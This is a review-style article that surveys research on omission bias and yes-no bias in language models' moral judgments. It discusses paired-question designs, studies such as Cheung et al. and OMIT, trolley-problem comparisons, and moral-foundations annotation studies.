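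Depending on the dilemma, added context could affect models more or less than it affected people. When a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform stated the harm that a ban would prevent, people's choices shifted moderately, but some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. In dilemmas that contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, added context changed people's choices a lot and the models' hardly at all. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them treat an order inside a story as binding. In dilemmas about assisted death, descriptions of agony changed people's choices but not those of most models.

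The main tests had step-by-step reasoning switched off. Turning it on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed the average context effects by no more than 1.5 points, except that Qwen's response to stated benefits fell from 17.5 points to 11.6. The lack of a control with morally irrelevant changes, which Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge, is a more important limitation. The variations that state a benefit or add emotion are 10 to 12 words longer than the originals, and all the extra words concern the side of the dilemma that favors breaking the rule. Adding a similar number of neutral words about the hostages would separate the effect of the moral content from the effect of the extra attention to one side.

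## Paired questions that test for omission bias and yes-no bias

In the hostage dilemma from Sauter and Schirmer's study, killing the gang's leader breaks a moral rule and is also the only option that requires action. A model that follows the rule and a model biased toward inaction would both spare the leader, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the rule or the bias produced it.

Psychologists have studied the preference for doing nothing since around 1990. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) includes a story about John, a tennis player who is about to face a stronger opponent with an allergy to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that he knows contains cayenne. In another, the opponent orders that dressing himself and John says nothing. John has the same aim in both endings and the opponent falls ill either way,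 but many participants judged the recommendation to be worse than the silence. In *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated an experiment from that paper with 313 people and found the effect again. They also extended it to a design in which each person sees only one version, which matters because people who see both may exaggerate the contrast.

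*Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) found a similar asymmetry in choices. Its participants imagined a flu that kills 10 in 10,000 young children and a vaccine that prevents the flu but sometimes kills. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many people refused vaccines much safer than that. Participants were even more reluctant when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous.

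John's story measures how harshly people judge an act, while the vaccine question measures what they would choose to do. Tests of language models mostly measure choices. In these tests, omission bias means favoring inaction even when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped.

Omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs. The two usually favor the same option, but they differ when preserving the status quo requires action, such as renewing a subscription that would otherwise lapse. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, credits experiments from the early 1990s with separating the two in people. Most tests of models have not been designed to separate them.

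### Separating inaction, outcomes and the word "no"

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. If a model answers "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?", the answer may reflect a preference for inaction, a judgment that the call matters more than the roommate, or just a yes-no bias toward "no".

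When the question becomes "Do you stay on the call?", "no" means leaving to help. A model that answers "no" both times contradicts itself by choosing both to stay and to leave. Answering "no" and then "yes" is consistent, but it could still reflect a preference for the call itself rather than for inaction.

To rule that out, the researcher has to change the situation too. Suppose the call hasn't started and the person is already sitting with the roommate. Helping now requires no action, while joining the call does. Two situations with two wordings each make four questions. Here are invented results for a model that leans toward helping, toward inaction and toward the word "no":

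| Situation | Question | Share of answers that choose inaction |
|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | 55% |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | 35% |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | 85% |
| With the roommate | Do you stay with the roommate? | 65% |

Averaging over the two situations cancels the preference for helping, because inaction helps the roommate in one and not in the other. Asked some form of "do you act?", the model refrains 70% of the time (the average of 55% and 85%). Asked "do you refrain?", it refrains 50% of the time. If r₁ and r₂ are these two percentages,

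omission bias = (r₁ + r₂)/2 − 50 = 10 points

"no" bias = (r₁ − r₂)/2 = 10 points

In the "do you act?" wording, both biases push toward refraining, so the model refrains 50 + 10 + 10 = 70% of the time. In the "do you refrain?" wording, the biases cancel out, so it refrains 50% of the time. A study that used only the first wording would report 20 points of omission bias, twice the true figure. A single question can mislead even more, since the omission bias would seem to be 5 points from the top row alone and 35 from the third.

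The same table also gives the preference for helping. The model refrains 45% of the time when helping requires action and 75% of the time when it doesn't. The preference is half of that gap, or 15 points.

The arithmetic assumes that the three effects add together, which can't hold near 0% or 100%. It also assumes that the swap changes only which option requires action. Walking out of a call might offend people more than failing to join one, in which case some of the apparent omission bias would be tact. Using many different situations helps, because such side effects are unlikely to shift the answers in the same direction in all of them.

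#### When only the situation changes

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the situation within each pair rather than just rewording the question. The researchers used a language model to turn difficult cases from Scherrer and colleagues' survey into pairs, and kept 218. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word in one version and is about to go ahead in the other. The questions are, respectively, "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?"

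If a model answers "yes" and then "no", the deer is killed in both situations, and if it answers "no" and then "yes", the deer is left alive in both. Lee and colleagues count both patterns as consistent, two "no" answers as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

"No" means inaction in both questions, so the test can't separate omission bias from yes-no bias. A program that printed "no" in reply to anything would get the highest possible score for omission bias. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered "no" twice in 55% of the pairs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 45%. Some of those answers may reflect omission bias and some yes-no bias. Adding questions where "no" means acting, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help separate the two.

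### Dilemmas, rewordings and everyday quarrels

The most influential study of both biases is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), in which Cheung, Maier and Lieder asked GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 either to answer as a person would or to advise someone on what to do.

Study 1 compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 cases. In 13 of them, a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning, which here means "committing sacrificial harm or breaking a moral rule for the greater good". Many of the stories come from real events. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which reused them, lists a lifeboat, a ransom, the killing of a tyrant and an assisted suicide, among others. The other nine cases were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts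 with the good of a group. In one, residents decide whether to save water during a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction and did so more often than people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that they favored inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule. Stricter rule-following, as in the hostage case, can't explain this pattern, because it would favor action whenever the rule required it. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, related work by the same group, tests this contrast by pairing a "CBR Action" dilemma, where acting serves cost-benefit reasoning, with a "Rule Action" dilemma, where acting follows the rule.

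Cheung and colleagues preregistered Study 2, recording their plans before they collected the data. They reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and gave them to 474 new participants. The models again leaned toward inaction more than people did. Most models also leaned toward answering "no", while people did not. Rewording the question could therefore change a model's decision or advice even though the physical act stayed the same. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, names GPT-4o as the only exception to the models' lean toward "no".

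Study 3, also preregistered, used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts, such as the trouble with the roommate and a choice between spending an evening with a partner or with friends. It used these because people don't usually ask chatbots about famous dilemmas involving lifeboats and tyrants, and the models' training data may include discussions of those dilemmas. The models showed both biases again. According to Dolan, the 491 human participants showed neither.

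For the yes-no effect in these everyday cases, 404 Media reports an average difference between wordings of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. The least affected model was about twice as sensitive to the wording as people were, and the most affected about seven times as sensitive. These figures are apparently full gaps between two wordings, so they should be compared with the gap of 20 points in the worked example, not the "no" bias of 10. Halving them gives biases of 2.3 points for people and 4.9 to 16.9 points for the models.

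The full gap is the more useful number for someone seeking advice. If a model's answers were otherwise fixed, a gap of 33.7 points would mean that at least a third of its recommendations reversed when the user phrased the same choice the other way around.

#### Two "no" answers that don't conflict

Whether two "no" answers contradict each other depends on the exact question. 404 Media summarizes the Reddit questions as whether the writer is in the wrong for doing something and whether they are in the wrong for not doing it. Answering "no" to both would be coherent, because often neither choice is wrong. For example, a person may spend the evening with their partner or with their friends and deserve no blame either way.

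The roommate questions don't have this problem because they ask what the person does, and someone on a call either leaves it or stays. For questions about blame or permission, a researcher should count two "no" answers as inconsistent only if exactly one of the options can be acceptable. Comparing the model with people partly guards against this error, since people answered the same questions and could also have thought that both options were fine. But a model that is only more lenient than people, and so more readily finds both options blameless, would still look biased on such questions.

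Huang's main test has a similar weakness. It asks whether the model approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it. Someone undecided can truthfully say "no" to both. Huang acknowledges that yes-or-no answers can't fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency, but notes that the models rarely stayed neutral when they could answer in their own words. Two other models read 23,035 such answers, and both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. This makes neutrality a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people often decide on a course of action without approving of it.

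### Helping when it takes no action

The models' preference for inaction is clearest in cases about helping others. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it did not.

(404 Media's first example of this contrast doesn't quite fit. It describes a person who hates a job that helps many people, and asks "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?" Staying is both the altruistic option and the inactive one in either wording. A proper swap needs a case in which the person has to leave or start something in order to help.)

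The arithmetic from the roommate table also works here. The models chose inaction in about 50% of the cases where helping required action and in 99.25% of those where it didn't. The average is about 75%, and its distance from 50% gives an omission bias of about 25 points. Half the gap between the two rates is also about 25 points, which is the models' preference for altruism. For people, both the omission bias and the preference for altruism are close to zero. The models' two preferences cancel out when helping requires action, so their answers look like people's, but add up when it doesn't, so they almost always choose inaction.

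These numbers are rough, since "about half" is imprecise and 99.25% is so close to 100% that the real preferences could be stronger. They still affect how to interpret Study 1's finding that models are more altruistic than people, because how altruistic a model looks depends on how many of the cases allow it to help by doing nothing. A study in which helping always required action could have concluded that models and people are equally altruistic, while one in which helping never required action could have concluded that models are almost perfectly altruistic.

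### What "amplified" means

The word "amplified" in the title of Cheung and colleagues' paper fits only one of the two biases. A bias is amplified if people have it and models have more of it. For example, if people's omission bias is 5 points and a model's is 15, the model has amplified it threefold. If people's bias is zero, the model's bias is new rather than amplified.

In the moral dilemmas of Studies 1 and 2, people showed omission bias to some extent, and the models amplified it. The paper's significance statement describes the models' bias against action as "stronger than in humans" and their yes-no bias, a lean toward "no", as one that "has not been found in people". For the everyday cases, Dolan's account implies that neither bias was amplified, since people didn't show omission bias there either.

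To claim that a model amplifies a bias, researchers need to show that the difference between the model's bias and people's is clearly above zero. It isn't enough that the model's bias is significant and people's is not. Researchers also need an equivalence test to claim that people don't have the bias. For example, the human gap of 4.6 points in the everyday cases can count as "none" only if a gap of that size is too small to matter.

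Psychologists have documented a yes-no bias in people for decades, but people usually tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, a bias called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for the same tendency in language models across several tasks and three languages. In English, the models leaned toward "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In German and Polish, they showed no clear pattern. The lean toward "no" is therefore probably not specific to moral questions, but findings from English dilemmas may not carry over to other languages.

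#### Averages over a crowd

People's average gap can be small even if a few of them are very biased. If 95.4% of people gave the same decision under either wording and 4.6% answered "no" to everything, the gap would be 4.6 points, but the people who always answered "no" would be more biased than any of the four models.

Firm opinions can also hide a bias in a model. Huang describes the probability that a model chooses a course of action as

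p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is how far the model favors the course on a scale from −1 to 1, which Huang measured with numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no questions. The wording shifts θ by m, upward when the wording favors the course and downward when it doesn't, and s is how gradually the answers change as θ does. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. For a dilemma on which the model favors neither side (θ = 0), the two wordings give 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. For one on which it strongly favors the course (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%, a gap of 4 points. Because the model is equally sensitive to wording in both cases, a small yes-no bias may mean only that the researcher asked about dilemmas on which the model strongly favored one side.

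This also affects comparisons between people and models. When a dilemma is easy for one and hard for the other, the difference between their yes-no gaps reflects both how sensitive they are to wording and how firm their opinions are. Reporting the gap separately for the cases on which each was most divided would be fairer.

### What a lean toward "no" consists of

Even a well-balanced pair of questions doesn't show why a model answers "no" too often. Huang distinguishes three possibilities: the model may favor the word "no" itself, it may favor whichever answer comes last in the instruction "answer yes or no", or it may favor a verdict, tending to reject (or accept) whatever the question proposes, however it has to express this.

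To separate the effect of the word from that of its position, Huang also reversed the printed order to "no or yes". In the usual order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off chose a course of action less often when "yes" stood for it than when "no" did, by a gap of 91 points. The word accounted for 70 of those points and the position for 21. Reversing the order reverses only the effect of position, so the gap with "no" first was 49 points (70 − 21). These figures are approximate because fewer than half of the planned sets of answers were complete enough to use.

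In a yes-or-no question, the verdict and the word always go together, so a preference for one can't be distinguished from a preference for the other. To separate them, Huang had the models answer with letters, where "A" sometimes meant yes and sometimes no, and also varied the printed order. GPT-5.6 Luna leaned strongly toward the affirmative verdict (0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum), even though its ordinary yes-no gap was close to zero. But when Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with fully rewritten questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, the lean shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The verdict effect may therefore have had as much to do with those two verbs as with a general preference for affirmative verdicts.

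The finding that the wording changed the models' answers still holds, but the remedy depends on whether the models favor a position or the word "no". Shuffling the printed order would reduce a position effect but not a preference for the word. Asking for a decision in free text avoids both the set words and their positions.

### Is preferring inaction a mistake?

The word "bias" implies an error, but many moral philosophers would dispute that omission bias is one, because they hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot gives a pair of cases in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In the first, rescuers can save five people from the tide only by leaving one person elsewhere to die. In the second, they can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road. Either rescue saves five people and leaves one dead, yet most people think the rescuers may leave the person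 in the first case but may not drive over the person in the second.

Warren Quinn argues in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989) that a right against being harmed must be stronger than a right to be helped to give people authority over themselves. If others could harm a person whenever it did more good than harm, that person's body and life would belong to everyone. On this view, a model's refusal to kill one person to save several reflects something important that counting only the deaths leaves out.

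In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels argues that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. He compares two men. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones means to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown without helping. Rachels finds Jones no better than Smith. Defenders of the distinction can answer that both men are so wicked that a further difference between them is hard to see, or that a factor can matter in some circumstances without mattering in all. The story about John and the salad dressing has almost the same structure as Rachels' example, so even the classic evidence of omission bias in people is evidence of error only if Rachels is right.

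Refusal in the vaccine study is harder to defend on these grounds. Quinn's argument is about protecting a person from being sacrificed for others, but here the same child bears the risk and gets the benefit, so a parent who refuses a vaccine that halves the child's risk of death isn't preventing such a sacrifice. Ritov and Baron accordingly describe the refusal as an overgeneralization of a distinction that is relevant elsewhere.

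The objection applies to some of the findings on models, but not to the yes-no bias. Leaving a call to help a roommate is the same act whether the question is phrased in terms of leaving or staying, and no moral theory makes its rightness depend on the wording. This assumes that the two questions are opposites, so the exact wording of the everyday cases matters.

It is much easier to dispute that models are wrong to prefer inaction in dilemmas where acting would break a moral rule. They are more reluctant to act than people are, which is enough to show that they are poor substitutes for human participants. Whether this makes them worse advisers depends on how much weight the distinction between doing and allowing deserves, and average human opinion can't settle that. Someone who thinks that people break rules too readily could even regard the models' stronger reluctance as an improvement.

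The objection is much weaker when acting breaks no rule. The doctrine restricts only actions that do harm, so it gives no reason to prefer inaction when acting would prevent harm without harming anyone. Dolan's report that models favored inaction in both kinds of dilemma is therefore better evidence of a real bias than the overall rate of inaction is.

The models' near-total altruism when helping takes no action also mostly holds up as evidence of bias. A defender of the distinction between acts and omissions could argue that walking away from a roommate one is already helping is worse than not going to help, because it withdraws aid. That might justify some difference between the two situations, but it seems unlikely to justify a jump from half to nearly all altruistic answers, and people showed no such jump.

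Lee and colleagues' scoring is open to the objection in a different way, because it assumes that a consistent moral view should favor the same outcome in both versions of a case. Some moral views concern what the agent may do, rather than which outcome is better. A driver may think it wrong to order the deer's death and equally wrong to overrule a friend who has decided on it. Two "no" answers then follow from a single principle, though Lee and colleagues would count them as biased. They do say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better.

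They give a more convincing example from medicine, in which a model advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled but advises against arranging it if it isn't. The patient's condition and the risks are the same in both versions. There might still be a reason to treat them differently, because a scheduled operation suggests that a doctor has examined the patient and thinks it necessary. To rule that out, the scenario would have to say that the operation was scheduled for some other reason, such as a clerical error.

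## Where the biases come from and whether newer models share them

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of omission bias and yes-no bias by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which was trained on responses from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not.

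The base model and the chat version had the same pretraining, so the difference between them points to post-training. Centaur also had extra training after pretraining, which suggests that extra training alone doesn't produce the biases. The likely cause is something specific to chat training. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behavior had caused the biases. The abstract says only that the biases "likely arise" from this training.

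Comparing finished models can't show which part of post-training is responsible. Raters may prefer cautious advice, for example, but Study 4 didn't test that. Llama is also only one model family, and other developers train their models differently.

A base model may also show no measurable bias simply because its answers are noisy. A model that answers at random chooses inaction half the time under either wording, so both its bias scores are zero. In the earlier example of Huang's formula, making the answers much noisier (raising s from 0.2 to 2) would shrink the gap between the two wordings from 46 points to 5. The base model's result would be more convincing if the model also answered easy moral cases correctly and consistently. Centaur's result needs a similar check, because *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises doubts about how it predicts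 people's choices.

### How much pretraining contributes

An experiment on other biases found that pretraining mattered more than finetuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Different developers had turned these models into assistants by training them on different collections of instructions and responses. The researchers trained each base model on both collections, three times per combination with different random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including framing effects and status quo bias.

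Models had more similar bias scores when they shared a base model than when they were trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main cause of the biases. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. But 0.10 is low, so the choice of base model leaves much of the variation unexplained.

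These findings conflict less with Study 4 than they first appear to. One of the biases was a tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. T5 showed almost none of this bias as a base model (−0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a lot in its original assistant version (0.50). OLMo's score fell from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model kept their original direction. Post-training may therefore bring out tendencies that a model already has from pretraining, and the same could be true of Llama's lean toward inaction.

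Neither study rules out the other's explanation. Itzhak and colleagues didn't test moral dilemmas, and they trained their models on example responses, not on human ratings, which Maier considers insufficient for avoiding such biases. Testing several model families on the same dilemmas after each step of post-training would be more informative.

### Omission bias in larger models

OMIT, the set of paired scenarios that includes the injured deer, covers more models than Study 4. For each model, Lee and colleagues report the share of pairs that show omission bias (two "no" answers), action bias (two "yes" answers) and a consistent preference for one outcome. The main test covered eight models, and an appendix adds five more (marked with an asterisk):

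| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6* | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat* | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
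| Grok 4.3* | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o* | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The larger model had less omission bias in all three families that allow a comparison (Gemma, Llama and Qwen). Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, because models within a family may also differ in training.

A model with a low omission rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest rates, but it chose to act in both versions of 23% of the pairs. Answering by coin toss would produce 25% omission bias, 25% action bias and 50% consistent answers, so the omission rate is hard to interpret without the action rate.

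Half the difference between the two rates equals the gap between a model's overall share of inaction and 50%. Gemma 3 12B is 27 points above 50%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is 8 points below. OMIT can't separate omission bias from a bias toward answering "no", so Gemma's 27 points are the sum of the two.

Much of the OMIT score may come from a habit of answering "no". GPT-4o, the only model that did not lean toward "no" in the tests by Cheung and colleagues, has the lowest omission rate of the 13 models in OMIT, though one model is thin evidence.

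The choice of scenarios also raised the rates. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer 657 pairs in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept a pair only if at least two of the roles consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight main models' average omission rate was about 30% on the selected pairs, 17% on a random sample of all 657, and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. Selecting hard cases is reasonable, but it means the table overstates how often the problem would arise in a broader set of dilemmas. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show that any of these models is more biased than people.

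#### Four attempts to reduce it

The main test allowed only a "yes" or "no". Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that asked for more, with these average results for the eight models:

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
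| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The last two prompts, which both asked for a tentative answer first, made omission bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that in difficult cases models tend to choose inaction first and then use the later steps to justify it.

Thinking step by step reduced omission bias the most, but partly by increasing action bias. Of 517 cases in which a model originally answered "no" twice, 52% became consistent, 14% changed to two "yes" answers and 34% stayed the same. Llama 3.1 70B's overall consistency fell from 84% to 75%. Models mentioned moral principles about equally often in the cases that became consistent (61%) and those that changed to two "yes" answers (62%).

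The principle prompt had the side effect of raising Llama 3.1 8B's omission rate from 49% to 90%. The reversed-default prompt raised it to 96%. Only these two prompts specified the final answer as "yes|no" on a single line, so the format may have caused some of the increase. Oh and Demberg found that equally trivial changes could alter a model's choices. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the average omission rate would be about 11% for both the principle prompt and the step-by-step prompt.

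### Reasoning models and the trolley problem

On average, step-by-step thinking reduced the share of inaction in OMIT from 62% to 50%. The shift toward action was much larger in a comparison of two OpenAI models on two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

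Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each question 1,000 times to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a model designed to reason before it answers. Pulling the lever was the answer in 41.5% of GPT-4o's replies and 99.2% of o1-mini's. On the footbridge question, none of GPT-4o's replies were to push the man, compared with 40.1% of o1-mini's. Another 33.1% of o1-mini's replies to that question were refusals, so about 60% of the answers it did give were to push.

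The results are consistent with the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more likely to choose the option that minimizes total harm. Pfeffer and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Joshua Greene that links utilitarian judgments in people to deliberate thought. They ask whether models that are better at logic also count lives more easily than they respect rights, which are harder to put into a calculation.

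However, o1-mini and GPT-4o are separate models, so they may differ in more than their reasoning. The OMIT comparison is better evidence because it changed the prompt and kept the model the same. The shift was also much smaller there, although the dilemmas were different.

In both trolley questions, answering "yes" means acting and saving more lives, so a higher rate of "yes" could reflect more utilitarian judgment, less omission bias or a tendency to say "yes". A fixed habit of saying "yes" can't explain everything, since o1-mini said "yes" far less often to the footbridge question. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking "Should I leave the lever alone?" and by testing a version in which the trolley is already heading for the one person and pulling the lever would send it toward the five.

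The prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked whether to pull the lever. It didn't describe the dilemmas, so the answers may depend on what each model had learned from published discussions. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no other dilemmas or wordings, so the shift may not extend beyond these two questions.

### Condemning someone for using group statistics

Models can also exaggerate people's disapproval of reasoning from group statistics. In 2019, Cao and colleagues found that people used the shares of men and women in a profession to make their own estimates, but condemned someone else for doing so. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

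In the main experiment, the model was given a scenario in which a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, then revised the estimate after being told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated tasks, it was told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. It rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.

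People's median ratings were between 3 and 4, at or just below the neutral midpoint. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four qualities and Claude's was 1. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness in all 840 conversations.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning. Bayes' rule shows why Person X could be right. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor and the woman is the nurse, and that doctors are eight times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If the man has performed surgery, the odds that he is the doctor rise from 70:30 to 560:30, a 95% chance. If the woman has performed surgery, the odds that she is the doctor rise from 30:70 to 240:70, a 77% chance.

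But the models' low ratings for accuracy follow from their own estimates. In another of the experiments, which asked about surgery directly, they estimated in at least 99% of trials that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If no nurse operates, anyone who has operated must be a doctor, and Person X is wrong to think the man is more likely to be one. People tended to say that some nurses perform surgery, so the charge of hypocrisy fits them better than it fits the models. It may still partly fit the models, because their final estimates were often below the 100% that their other answers implied. A factual mistake also doesn't explain why Claude rated the statement as extremely unfair.

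Whether the models exaggerate people's disapproval depends on the model and the experiment. In a pilot study without the airline task, the median of the four ratings combined was 1.75 for people, 2.00 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for Claude. When the statement was about construction workers instead of doctors, people's disapproval was no longer statistically significant, but the models' remained strong. In a game with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favored the man and 15 cents to one who called the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents, respectively.

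Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would be harsher, because Anthropic trains it to follow a written set of principles. Claude was harsher, but a comparison of two companies' models can't show that the principles were the reason. Testing this would require comparing versions of Claude trained with and without the principles.

### What is known about the newest models

No published study appears to have given the strongest models of late 2026 and a group of people the same paired questions about acting and not acting, so it is unknown whether those models exaggerate human omission bias. OMIT includes some fairly recent models, such as Grok 4.3, but no people. In Huang's tests, yes-no bias in recent models ranged from almost none (GPT-5.6 Luna) to very large (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

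Biases do not necessarily fade as models improve. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* tested whether models judge people's competence from their faces. GPT-4o made the choice that the bias predicts in 88% of 600 trials, GPT-5 in 94% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 96%. When the faces differed least, the gap between GPT-4o and the newer models was wider, with rates of 70%, 84% and 87%. The newer models may be more biased in this task because they are better at seeing small differences between faces.

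### Whether less bias means better decisions

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether developers should try to remove such biases. They argue that mental shortcuts often serve people well and that an apparent error may be a sensible response to the circumstances. For example, a doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate instead of its death rate may be giving the patient some hope.

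They also argue that no correction is neutral. If a driverless car stays on course, it hits three pedestrians, and if it turns, it hits one. A car biased toward inaction will stay on course, but a developer who corrects this has to decide that turning is better.

The results above partly support them. Gemini 2.0 Flash had little omission bias but considerable action bias. o1-mini favored inaction less than GPT-4o did, partly because it was more likely to recommend pushing a man to his death. Whether this is an improvement depends on one's moral views.

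Dentella and colleagues extend the argument to yes-no bias, but it is much weaker there. If a model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it, one of those answers is bad advice, whichever choice is right. Fixing the contradiction removes one source of bad advice, though the model can still be consistently wrong. A question's wording can carry some information, because a user who asks "Should I leave?" may already want to leave, but that hardly justifies a steady lean against whatever the user proposes.

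Leaving a bias in place isn't neutral either, especially if the developer's own training introduced it. Dentella and colleagues describe keeping the biases that work well in practice as an alternative to removing them all. They note that someone then has to decide what counts as working well, and that the answer will vary with the situation. For omission bias, a sensible start would be to keep a model's reluctance to kill one person to save five and correct its reluctance to cancel an operation that a clerk scheduled by mistake.

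## Annotation studies and Bayesian models of human disagreement

In annotation studies, people or LLMs label the moral concerns expressed in a text, such as a tweet, instead of judging an act. Researchers often take the list of concerns from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A tweet that asks people to stand with the troops expresses loyalty, and one that calls marriage sacred expresses sanctity. A text can express several of these concerns or none.

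Recognizing a moral appeal is different from agreeing with it. An annotator who sees marriage as a legal contract should still mark the tweet about marriage for sanctity. A good annotation score is therefore weak evidence that an LLM's own verdicts match people's. News coverage can blur this difference. The news site Virgule asked in a French headline about *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) whether AI was better than humans on moral questions, though the LLMs in the study had only labeled texts.

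People often disagree about the labels. The agreement scores that Skorski and Landowska report for crowd workers who labeled news excerpts correspond to the same answer in only 67% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the foundation. Some of this disagreement comes from inexperience. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people who had worked on the project for between a few months and more than two years decided whether each of 150 texts was moralizing, and the experts agreed with one another the most. Some concerns are also harder to spot than others. When five LLMs rated stories for *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), care was easier to annotate than purity (also called sanctity).

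### The reference label decides the result

When annotators disagree, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a text counts as expressing a concern. Some go by the majority, and others count a text if even one annotator flags it. These rules have led to opposite conclusions about LLMs.

Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, applied the majority rule to a collection of Reddit comments. They first removed many difficult cases, including comments with only one annotator and comments that some annotators called non-moral and others assigned to a moral foundation. This left 5,594 of nearly 18,000 comments.

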